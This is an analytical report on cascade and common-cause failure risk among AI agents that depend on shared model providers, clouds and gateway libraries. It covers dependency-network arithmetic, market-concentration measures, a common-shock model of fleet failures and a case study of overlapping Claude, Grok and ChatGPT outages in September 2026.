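# Modeling cascade risk among AI agents that depend on shared models and services

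## What deployed agents share and how shared services fail

An AI agent is software that takes actions, such as calling tools or changing records, to complete a task for its user. Most agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model used as the base for many applications. Few companies can afford to train the strongest of these models, so many organisations buy access from the same few providers, and those providers often rent computers from the same few cloud companies.

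Cascade risk is the possibility that a fault in one of these shared services stops or corrupts the work of many organisations at once, and that these failures then cause others. Engineers have built mathematical models of this problem for power grids, and economists have built them for banking. Whether those models apply to AI agents depends on what the agents share and what happens when something they share fails.

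### One task, from request to action

Take a refund agent at an online retailer. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back. A typical sequence runs like this:

1. The message reaches the agent's program, which runs on servers that the retailer rents from a cloud company.
2. The program sends its credentials to an identity service and receives a token, a short-lived digital pass that other services check before they respond.
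3. The program sends the customer's message, the retailer's refund rules and a list of available tools to a gateway, a service that forwards requests to one or more model providers and keeps track of the cost.
4. The provider runs the foundation model on that text and returns the output. Here the output is a structured request to look up the order.
5. The program passes this request to a tool server, which gives agents access to databases and other software. The tool server reads the order and returns the record.
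6. The program adds the record to the text and goes back to step 3. After a few rounds the model's output is an instruction to refund £40, a tool server carries it out, and the money moves.

A supplier is anything an agent needs from outside its own organisation. The refund needs five: the cloud, the identity service, the gateway, the provider and the tool server. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all five are working at once about 99.5 per cent of the time (0.999⁵). The agent is then down for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, compared with 0.7 hours for any one of the services.

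The independence assumption is doubtful because the services may share a supplier. If the gateway, the identity service and the provider all rent from the same cloud, a fault there stops all three at once. As long as each service keeps its 99.9 per cent availability, the retailer loses slightly fewer hours in total, because the outages overlap. But other companies' agents that depend on that cloud stop in the same hours.

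### Stopping, slowing down and answering wrongly

Computer engineers had terms for service failures well before there were AI agents. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a delivered service departs from correct service. It distinguishes halt failures (the service stops), timing failures (the answer comes too early or too late) and content failures (the answer is wrong). In this taxonomy, a supplier's failure enters the user's system as an external fault, which may or may not cause the user's own service to fail. Backups can compensate for the fault, or the system may never use the faulty part.

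In October 2025, a disruption stopped DynamoDB, Amazon's cloud database service, in Northern Virginia for 14.5 hours. According to Amazon's account, quoted on a software developer's weblog (Willison, 2025), two copies of a program that maintains the service's network addresses got out of step. The slower copy wrote an old plan over a newer one. The faster copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the regional service. An agent's program that meets a failure like this usually gets an error message or no reply, so it can at least detect the problem and wait, call a person, or fail over (switch to a backup supplier). Half-finished tasks are harder to handle, such as a refund that the order database shows as paid although the payment tool never ran.

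A slow service is harder to classify because its answers are correct but late. If each model call takes fifteen seconds instead of three, an agent that needs twenty calls for a task takes five minutes instead of one. Programs also set time limits. They treat a late answer as no answer and usually send the request again. Slowness is therefore the failure most likely to make itself worse, since an agent that tries three times can send an already slow service three times its normal traffic.

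Wrong answers are the least visible kind of service failure. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that one bug degraded a small percentage of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model from 5 August to 4 September 2025, with a larger effect in the last week. Another bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The service stayed up throughout. Anthropic opened the incident only in early September, about a month after the first bug began, and thanked users for reports that helped isolate the faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists misrouted requests, odd characters and broken code among the symptoms, and reports that Anthropic admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025)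 highlights a point from the community's reaction, that running the service on three different hardware platforms makes such faults harder to manage.

In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, this failure was unsignalled, because no warning reached the user, and inconsistent, because only some users got correct service. A small percentage of bad answers is a nuisance for a person in a chat window, but agents are more exposed because they make many calls per task and act on the results. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of answers are bad, that they fall at random, and that a task takes fifty calls. The chance of at least one bad answer per task is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Anthropic's record gives no figure for its "small percentage" or for what customers' agents did with the bad output.

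Faults can also arise outside the model. In spring 2026 users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code, its kit for building agents and its Cowork product, all fixed by 20 April. The API, through which other companies' programs call the models directly, was unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users described such different symptoms because the changes were unrelated and each affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and warnings from security professionals about dangerously degraded code. A fault can therefore affect only one of two organisations that use the same model from the same provider, a difference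 that a dependency map with a single entry for "Anthropic" would miss.

### A network of one hundred organisations

Such a map is a graph, a set of nodes (points) joined in pairs by links (lines). In a dependency network, the nodes are organisations, agents and suppliers, and a link between two nodes shows that one needs the other to work. The degree of a node is the number of links it has.

In a small example, one hundred organisations each depend on one of four providers (A, B, C and D), and each provider depends on one of two clouds (X and Y).

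| Provider | Organisations that use it | Cloud it rents from | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | X | 41 |
| B | 30 | Y | 31 |
| C | 20 | X | 21 |
| D | 10 | Y | 11 |

The shares are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and real market shares would have to be measured. The starting assumptions are that every organisation is the same size, runs one agent, uses one provider and has no backup.

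If provider A stops, 40 organisations stop. If X stops, A and C stop with it and 60 organisations are down, although X has only two links, fewer than any provider. If cloud Y stops, 40 organisations are down, as many as when A stops alone. Counting a node's links is therefore a poor way to judge how dangerous it is; a better measure is the number of organisations that depend on it, directly or indirectly. Whether X's failure is a cascade or a single common cause needs careful distinction.

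A component is a set of nodes in which a path of links leads from any node to any other. The drawing has two. One contains X, A, C and their 60 organisations, for 63 nodes, and the other contains Y, B, D and their 40, for 43 nodes. If the number of organisations grows to a million with the same shares, X's component still holds about 60 per cent of all nodes. A giant component is one that keeps a fixed share of the nodes however large the network becomes. Both components meet that definition because the drawing is so tidy. The random networks that mathematicians usually study have at most one giant component.

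Suppose an organisation that uses A signs a second contract with B as a backup. This adds one line to the network and merges the two components into one of 106 nodes. The backup makes the organisation safer, but it also lets trouble on X's side reach Y's, because the organisation's requests will move to B when A stops.

### Early statements of the worry

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" and contains the first extended statement of the worry about shared models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues observed that almost all leading language systems of the time were adaptations of a few models such as BERT and T5. They called this homogenization and wrote that it "creates single points of failure". The report deals mostly with inherited defects. A bias in the base model, or malicious examples that an attacker plants in its training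 data, can affect every application built on that model. The report covers interruptions of service more briefly. It mentions attacks that flood a provider with requests, and compares a foundation model to a part used in many cars or airplanes, where one manufacturing failure has consequences across sectors.

Bommasani and colleagues also gave the best counterargument. A shared layer of software, such as an operating system, is a prime target, but it can draw on far more resources for its defence than any single application could. Sharing may therefore make failures rarer but larger. The report had no numbers to show which effect outweighs the other. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the market for these models naturally tends towards concentration, so market forces alone will not deal with the resulting systemic risks and regulators have to step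 in.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write that if a few similar models power many agents, the network has a highly non-uniform degree distribution, in which most nodes have few links and a few have very many, as in the drawing above. The agents that depend on those few nodes share failure modes, security holes and biases. Hammond and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to be larger, faster and denser than the human networks they replace. They also draw a warning from research on power grids, where the lines most likely to bring down the network are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded.

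Hammond and colleagues had one language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. This is evidence that errors build up along a chain of rewrites, but it doesn't measure the rate at which failures pass between organisations. They called for simulations to study that, and said the main difficulty is making a simulation realistic enough to predict anything but simple enough to analyse.

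Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) drew on the study of complex systems in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. Their main example is a power cut that causes an internet outage, which causes further power cuts. They argued that small defects in a foundation model can spread in a similar way through the many settings that use it, and that the danger rises with the number of connections between AI systems and everything else. They concluded that when harm multiplies as it spreads, waiting for complete evidence can result in orders of magnitude more harm than acting early. The argument is sound if AI failures do multiply, but that still needs to be shown, and they left the study of specific settings to future work.

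None of the work by Bommasani, Hammond, Kolt and their colleagues produced a calibrated model, meaning equations whose numbers come from measurement. Later work has done more to define the categories of risk than to measure it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, separate the failure of one widely used model from the failure of several models together. Buying from two providers may not protect against the second kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models from separate developers seem to process information in similar ways, and so may share weaknesses. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, worked through scenarios in electricity and social welfare and judged that research on the subject was only beginning.

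The most detailed account of a cascade among agents is fictional. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a scenario set in July 2028, in which a minor bug at a major provider leads the agents of many internet companies to start servers at rival clouds. The rivals' own agents mistake the surge of requests for an attack and lock customers out. Each step involves a quantity, such as how much traffic moves, how much spare capacity the rivals have, or how quickly they react.

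A useful model has to estimate how far a failure spreads, how fast it spreads and how likely it is. In the hundred-organisation example, 60 organisations stop when X stops, and the number of the other 40 that stop depends on whether B and D can carry the work that arrives from A and C. Speed matters because people can only intervene in a failure that they notice in time. Amazon's addresses vanished at once, while Anthropic's bugs ran for a month. Likelihood matters because a smaller failure can do more harm on average if it is more common. Suppose A stops for one day every year and X for one day every ten years. Over a decade, A's own failures cause 400 organisation-days of downtime and X's cause 60. X's failure would still be worse for a hospital system that could cope with 40 organisations down but not with 60.

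## The measured network of who depends on whom

The hundred-organisation example uses made-up shares. Real figures exist for only some layers of the network. The link between organisations and model providers is the best covered, mostly because investors want to know which providers lead the market. Much less is public about the clouds and data centres the providers run on. There are some traffic counts and known incidents for gateways, code libraries and tool servers, but no reliable shares.

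### Shares of model use

The newest estimate, in Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), gives Anthropic 55 per cent of what enterprises spend on model APIs, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent. Menlo is a venture capital firm and an investor in Anthropic. Its report from a year earlier, *2025*, by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), gave shares of 40, 27 and 21 per cent. For that report, they asked about 500 US decision-makers what share of their AI work went to each model, weighted the answers by the size of each application and compared the result with published accounts.

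*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the rival investor a16z, puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56 per cent, compared with Menlo's 27 per cent from 2025. The 2025 figure is the right comparison because a16z's respondents were still forecasting 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, a16z, which has a stake in OpenAI, polled 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Each investor's survey puts a company it partly owns in first place. That need not be bias, since a16z asked only very large companies and may have counted more kinds of spending. Because the two figures differ by 29 points, anyone who uses one in a model should also run the model with the other.

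Payment records don't rely on executives' memories. Ramp, which issues corporate cards, has an index that tracks which AI vendors its customers pay. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment during the month. In October 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that 44.8 per cent of the businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models.

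| Source | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, November 2026 | Enterprise API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Tully and colleagues, December 2025 | Enterprise API spending | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| a16z, forecast for 2026 | Large companies' model spending | 18% | 53% | 18% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | US businesses that pay the vendor | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |

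Ramp's figures also show the minimum share of businesses that use two providers. Only 56.8 per cent paid any AI vendor, but the shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 per cent. At least 28.6 per cent of businesses must therefore have paid both, which is half of those that paid any vendor. The assumption of one provider per organisation is wrong for this large group. Paying both providers doesn't by itself give a business a backup. If the engineers use Claude and the support desk uses GPT, an outage at either company stops part of the business.

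Spending is also a poor guide to how many organisations a failure would reach. Kharazian found that 1 per cent of businesses, mostly venture-backed firms in technology and finance, account for 80 per cent of the two companies' revenue. A provider with 55 per cent of the spending could therefore serve a much smaller share of the organisations.

None of these figures counts agents, so a provider's share of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) or dollars can't be read as its share of agents. Menlo Ventures reports that agents account for 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a gateway in which it also invests. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does, and concluded that people still direct most of it. Both can be true, because an engineer who starts a coding agent on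 Tuesday morning creates agent traffic during office hours.

### Concentration as a single number

Economists usually summarise market shares with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here sᵢ is supplier i's share of customers (or of spending). H is also the chance that two customers picked at random use the same supplier. Its inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of suppliers, meaning the number of equally large suppliers that would give the same H. Four suppliers with a quarter of the market each give H = 0.25 and an effective number of 4.

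In the running example, the providers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, so H = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. The two clouds they run on have shares of 60 and 40 per cent, so H = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

| Layer | Suppliers | H | Effective number | Organisations lost if the largest fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | 4 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 40 of 100 |
| Clouds | 2 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 60 of 100 |

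Two organisations picked at random share a cloud, the layer beneath their providers, more often than not, so a regulator who counts only providers would understate the concentration.

The same calculation gives an effective number of about 3.5 providers for Menlo's 2025 shares and about 2.4 for its 2026 shares. (The small providers grouped as "others" change these results by a tenth or so.) The a16z forecast gives between 2.8 and 2.9. The surveys differ on which provider leads, but in each, enterprise spending is about as concentrated as if it were split evenly among two to four companies.

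The market looks less concentrated when measured by usage instead of spending. Menlo Ventures reports that open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, get 4 per cent of the spending but 19 per cent of the usage. If the remaining usage splits the way spending does, which is a guess, the effective number for 2026 rises from 2.4 to between 3.1 and 3.5, depending on how many companies host the open models.

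The index doesn't account for backups or indirect suppliers, and it treats two providers as unrelated even if their models tend to make the same mistakes. The share of organisations that stop when a given node fails is more useful for assessing cascade risk, and calculating it requires tracing the links.

### Direct and indirect dependency

An organisation depends directly on a supplier that it uses itself. It depends indirectly on whatever its suppliers need. A dependency is critical if the user has no working alternative. The share of organisations lost when node j fails is then

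L(j) = (organisations that reach j through critical links) / (all organisations)

In the example L(A) = 0.40 and L(X) = 0.60, although no organisation has a contract with X.

Researchers have already measured this for websites. In October 2016 attackers flooded Dyn, a company that ran DNS (the internet's address book) for many sites. The attack affected services including Twitter and Spotify (Kashaf, Zarate and colleagues, 2018, *Oh, What a Fragile Web We Weave*), and 178,000 domains in all.

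Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020), in *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*, mapped the 100,000 most popular websites. For each site, they identified who supplied its DNS, its content delivery (copies of the site kept close to its users) and the certificates that browsers check, and whether the site had an alternative supplier. They then did the same for the suppliers. Netflix, for instance, got certificates from Symantec, which used Verisign for DNS, so a fault at Verisign could reach Netflix through Symantec.

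They found that 89 per cent of the sites depended critically on at least one outside supplier, and that the three largest suppliers of a service could affect 50 to 70 per cent of the sites. Indirect links multiplied the reach of some popular suppliers by up to 25.

They also compared 2016 with 2020 to see whether site owners had learned from the attack. According to figures reposted in Vumetric's *How prevalent is DNS spoofing?* (2020), 6 per cent of sites went from critical dependence to running their own DNS. But 10.7 per cent of those that had run their own became critically dependent, and overall dependence rose slightly.

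The same steps would work for agents: sample organisations, list each agent's suppliers, check which have a working substitute, repeat this for the suppliers themselves, and measure again a year later. The data would be harder to get. Anyone can look up which company runs a website's DNS, because browsers need that information, but an agent's call to a model passes privately between servers. A researcher would need contracts, gateway logs or the providers' cooperation.

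### The clouds behind the providers

The fullest public account of this layer covers only one provider. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main cloud suppliers and also describes deals with SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the company's minimum commitments at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Their shares of the total give an effective number of about 2.6 clouds. But these commitments cover spending over several years and don't show where Claude runs today.

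All three cloud providers are also Anthropic's investors, competitors and customers. Amazon resells Claude through Bedrock, its platform for business customers (Fortune, 2026). A company that gets Claude this way pays Amazon, so a count of Anthropic's direct customers would not include it.

OpenAI has announced contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, among others, while Google runs its Gemini models largely in its own data centres. Amazon and Microsoft supply both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google supplies Anthropic while competing with it. If an organisation uses Claude and keeps GPT or Gemini as a backup, both models may run on the same cloud without the organisation knowing it.

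Unlike the providers in the example, Anthropic does not depend on a single cloud. It has built software that assigns work to different chips in different clouds, partly to rely less on any one supplier. How much this helps depends on whether the work can move when a cloud stops. Suppose provider A in the example splits its work evenly between X and Y:

- If A can move everything to the surviving cloud, X's failure stops only C's 20 organisations, and Y's failure stops the 40 that use B and D. The worst case falls from 60 to 40.
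- If A can't move anything, X's failure costs C's 20 organisations plus half of A's work, which is equivalent to 40 organisations. Y's failure costs the equivalent of 60. The worst case is as bad as before, and has only moved from X to Y.

The Herfindahl index for the clouds is 0.52 in both cases. Anthropic has not published any test of how much of its traffic could move, or how quickly, if Amazon or Google went down.

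### A data centre rented from a rival

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic was renting it from SpaceX, which also owns a competitor, SpaceXAI. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported on 6 May that Anthropic made the deal because it had been short of capacity and was rationing customers' usage.

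SpaceX had its own reasons to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Elon Musk said SpaceXAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had struggled with delays between Colossus 1 and its other sites and with mixed generations of chips.

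A business that uses Claude and keeps Grok as its backup may still be exposed to a single power failure, even though it has separate contracts for models from competing companies. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic's agreements cover capacity at both Colossus sites, and SpaceX was training Grok 5 at the second. A power failure at the second site could therefore affect both companies. It is unclear whether it would interrupt both services, because neither company publishes which data centres answer which requests, and a customer can't tell from Claude's answer where it ran.

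A supplier can also withdraw without any technical fault. The first agreements let either side leave on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets out later terms, under which the earliest notice dates are in January and March 2027 and the price is about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Unlike a power cut, the loss of that capacity would be slow and visible in advance, but customers could again face rationing if nothing replaced it.

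The size of the dependency is uncertain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 from a provider it does not name. That equals about half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter, but the share of its computing is probably smaller because short-term capacity costs more per unit. SpaceX took in almost the same amount from a "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. The close match suggests that the two sums are the same, but neither company has confirmed this.

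Such gaps are common. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. The two companies named each other in only four. Only Anthropic named the partner in eight, only the partner named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two. For example, Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai, although Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to it. Anthropic had just published a 318-page prospectus, so a map of a provider that discloses less would have more gaps.

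### Shared code below the model

Gateways come in two forms. A hosted gateway such as OpenRouter runs on its owner's servers, so an outage there cuts off every customer at once. A gateway library is code that each organisation installs on its own machines, so no central outage can stop it, but a bad release can reach everyone who installs it.

LiteLLM, a widely used library of the second kind, lets a program call many different models through one interface. In March 2026 attackers published versions of it that contained code for stealing passwords and access keys. Every provider's models kept working normally. The attack exposed organisations that installed a bad version before it was removed, whichever provider they used. Some had never chosen LiteLLM themselves but got it through other agent software that installs it automatically.

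Such an attack on a gateway can expose the keys for all of an organisation's providers, because the gateway often holds them all. A company that signs up with three providers to be safe may reach all three through one library. If the keys are stolen, the company has to replace every one, and its agents may stop while it does so. In the running example, if 50 of the 100 organisations used the same library, a bad release could reach all 50, more than the failure of provider A would. It could also hit both halves of the network, even though they share no provider or cloud.

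The figure of 50 is invented because the real number is unknown. Download counts are public, but they don't reliably measure use, because one company's automated systems may download a library thousands of times a day while another company keeps a single copy for months. Use of tool servers is even harder to measure, because public directories list thousands of them but show only that they exist.

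### What nobody has measured

No public dataset links organisations to their agents, the agents to their providers and the providers to their clouds. Without those links, nobody can calculate L(j) for a real cloud or gateway. Published market shares also leave out how many organisations have a tested backup, and how many of those backups run in the same data centre as the original.

Insurers have a direct interest in these numbers because one failure could bring claims from many policyholders at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by a company that underwrites AI risk, describes the risk from agents as "largely unpriced and invisible". Its figure that three providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments comes from another source, not from its own count. Its proposals include having insurers track how much of their business depends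 on each frontier model and work with providers to monitor policyholders' use. An insurer that did both could learn which of its customers would be disrupted together if a model provider failed. To learn the same about a cloud provider, it would also need the model providers to disclose where their models run.

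## Telling a common cause from a cascade

The cloud X outage in the hundred-organisation example is a common-cause failure, in which several parties fail together because something they all rely on has failed. It looks like a cascade because each failure leads to the next, but all 60 organisations that lose their agents needed X from the start. Anyone with a full map of critical links could have listed them in advance.

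A cascade is a sequence of failures in which earlier ones cause later ones. The term is most useful when no shared dependency explains the later failures. Suppose A stops and its customers switch to B, which runs on the other cloud and doesn't need X. B then breaks down under the extra work. If A's customers had waited, B would have kept running.

A coincidence is an overlap between failures that have separate causes.

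### What each pattern predicts

| | Common cause | Cascade | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nearly together | One after another, with delays that the mechanism can explain | Unrelated, though more often in busy hours |
| Order | No fixed order among the users | Follows the route by which the failure spreads | None |
| Recovery | Starts for everyone once the shared part works again | Can come long after the repair of the first fault | Each service recovers after its own repair |
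| Remedy | Suppliers that don't share the part, or a sturdier part | Spare capacity, and limits on retries and sudden shifts of work | More reliable services, or any independent backup |

Mistaking a common cause for a cascade, or the reverse, can waste money or make the failure worse. A backup contract doesn't help when the common cause also affects the backup, and it can worsen a cascade by sending displaced work to a service with no spare capacity.

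One outage can contain both patterns. According to OpenAI (2026), failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider cut traffic to and from one region at 14:44 UTC on 23 July 2026. Service began to recover at 18:16, but the provider's automatic defences against traffic floods then caused a second wave of disruption, and service did not fully recover until about 21:26. Nearly half of the outage came after service first began to recover. Better maintenance would have prevented the first wave, but addressing the second also required changes to the automatic defences.

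Reported start times are less precise than they look. Companies write their own status pages, often after users have begun to complain, and two accounts of the same incident can differ by 15 minutes. Reported times that are five minutes apart are therefore almost no evidence of which failure came first, though times an hour apart are better evidence.

### The common-shock model

The simplest model of a common cause has N agents that use the same supplier. On any day, with probability c, one event disables all of them. On other days each agent fails independently with probability p, for instance because of a bug in its own code. Let F be the share of agents that are down on a given day. Its long-run average is

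E[F] = c + (1 − c)p

This doesn't depend on N, so adding agents leaves the average unchanged. The number of agents matters for how much F varies from day to day:

Var(F) = (1 − c)p(1 − p)/N + c(1 − c)(1 − p)²

The first term comes from the agents' own failures. It shrinks as N grows, because one agent's failure hardly matters in a large fleet. The second term comes from the common event and does not depend on N.

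Financial risk managers often measure such a risk by its expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst outcomes. Suppose that p is 1 per cent, that c is 0.1 per cent (one day in about three years), and that the worst 1 per cent of days count. The average share of agents down on those days is then:

| Number of agents | Own failures only | With the common shock added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4% | 14.0% |
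| 10,000 | 1.3% | 11.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 10.9% |

Without the shock, the share of a large fleet that stops on a given day is almost perfectly predictable. With the shock, the average share stopped on the worst days never falls below about 10.9 per cent, because the whole fleet stops on one in ten of those days. This minimum is (c + (q − c)p)/q, where q is the share of days that count as worst, c is the share of days with the shock (no larger than q), and p is an agent's chance of stopping on any other day.

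Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that expected shortfall has a floor of this kind for a fleet of agents built on one foundation model. In their model, the floor remains however large the fleet grows. Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, but they write in their own names and call the work preliminary.

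Nagaraj and Lee treat an accident, such as a bad update, as a trigger that hits the whole fleet at a time unrelated to what the fleet does. A deliberate attack is different because the attacker chooses the target. If the attacker's gain grows in proportion to the fleet while the cost of the attack stays fixed, the risk floor rises too. They also show that agents can develop a common factor without a shared shock if they defer to each other more under stress. A cascade could then look like a common cause.

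They conclude that monitoring can't remove the floor, so regulators should limit shared dependence on any single model beforehand. The strongest version of this argument assumes that harm is irreversible, so no review can intercept a harmful action once an agent takes it. That may hold for a payment that nobody can recall, but it fits an outage that only delays refunds less well, because faster detection reduces the damage even if it can't prevent the outage.

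The numbers in the work are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe calibration as the central open problem. If c in the table were one day in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the floor would be 1.1 per cent, barely above the 1.0 per cent that the agents' own failures produce. That there is a floor follows almost directly from assuming that one event can hit every agent, but its size depends on how often such events happen and how many agents they stop. A shock that disables a tenth of a supplier's users adds only about a tenth as much to the floor as one that disables them all.

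### Three providers fail on 3 September 2026

On Thursday, 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed in overlapping windows. The times below are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37–12:56 | Errors on one Claude model, Sonnet 5 |
| 13:23 or 13:26 | Anthropic's main incident begins |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its apps and through its API |
| 14:43 | A routing error starts to block some users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
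| 14:45–15:15 | Complaints about Google's Gemini rise sharply |
| 15:17 | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 16:16 | Anthropic's incident ends |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident resolved |
| about 17:07 | Grok recovers |

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* both took Claude's times from Anthropic's status page, but they differ by three minutes on when the main incident began. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) is the source for the routing error. Grok's recovery time is calculated from the outage length of 3 hours 37 minutes given in Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

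There is good evidence that the Claude and Grok failures had a common cause. That afternoon SpaceX blamed Grok's failure on "an outage at our Memphis compute center", according to WIRED, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents computers there. A week later, *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese report by 杨 that draws partly on The Information, said that construction work had accidentally affected a power line and that, according to SpaceX, the fault had also affected customers who rent its computers, including Anthropic and Google.

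The timing is consistent with a link between the outages. The two services failed within minutes of each other, and Claude recovered about 50 minutes before the other, as one would expect given that Anthropic has other clouds to use. Anthropic mentioned only an "infrastructure issue" and didn't name a supplier, although days earlier it had blamed an upstream cloud provider for a different fault. The evidence for the link is therefore SpaceX's statement, the rental contract and the timing.

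Bommasani and colleagues' counterargument that a shared layer can be better defended did not hold at Memphis. 杨 reports, from people familiar with the matter, that SpaceX's first two data centres opened with a fraction of the redundancy usual at other large cloud companies, so one equipment failure could stop a whole cluster. SpaceX's new managers are adding backup power and cooling, which addresses this common cause without requiring customers to do anything.

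ChatGPT's outage is harder to explain this way. It began 77 minutes after Claude's, a delay that the failure of a shared power line or cloud would not normally cause. Notebookcheck found no entry in Microsoft's incident history for the eastern US cloud region that much of the coverage blamed. Amazon and Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, had reported no major incident either.

A cascade would explain the delay. Users who lost Claude and Grok may have moved to ChatGPT, and the extra traffic may have led to the routing error. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes a possibly similar earlier outage, when ChatGPT and Claude were down one morning and Perplexity, an AI search service, failed under a surge of requests.

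The evidence for a cascade on 3 September is weak. ChatGPT drew more than 35,000 complaints at its peak on Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports of failures, against about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. If complaints are a rough guide to the number of users, few users were displaced from Claude and Grok compared with the number already using ChatGPT. Agents that fail over automatically would have sent their requests to OpenAI's API, but OpenAI listed only ChatGPT and Codex components as affected. Engineers could still have moved from Claude Code to Codex by hand.

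Routing errors also happen without an outside cause. In another incident, OpenAI traced a 40-minute disruption to its own configuration change, which had sent too much traffic to too few machines. OpenAI has since published a write-up of the September incident, which may show whether anything outside the company set off that error.

Gemini may be the best candidate for a cascade that day. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* relays a report of Gemini complaints and failed API calls at nearly the same time as ChatGPT's 34-minute routing error. A power fault in Memphis is an unlikely cause, because it should have affected Gemini more than an hour earlier. Users switching from ChatGPT to Gemini would better explain the timing, but Google never confirmed an incident.

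Most likely, therefore, Claude and Grok failed from a common cause and OpenAI had a separate fault. The distinction made little difference that day to a customer of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Duke University's IT office tracked both failures in one notice (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026), which it closed at 18:33 UTC, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI declared its incident over.

### How much overlap chance would produce

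Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three services to go down at once. How unusual this is depends on how often each one fails. If three independent services are each degraded 1 per cent of the time, all three are degraded at the same time for 0.01³ of the year, or about 32 seconds. The September overlap lasted at least 34 minutes, the length of the routing error. At that rate, chance would produce an overlap as long as September's about once in 65 years.

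Better data change this figure enormously, and not all in the same direction:

| Assumption | Triple overlap per year | One 34-minute overlap every |
|---|---|---|
| Each service degraded 1% of the time | 32 seconds | 65 years |
| Downtime from the status pages | 7 seconds | 300 years |
| 1% each, all within 40 shared working hours a week | 9 minutes | 4 years |
| Hours with an open incident, January 2026 | 38 minutes | 11 months |

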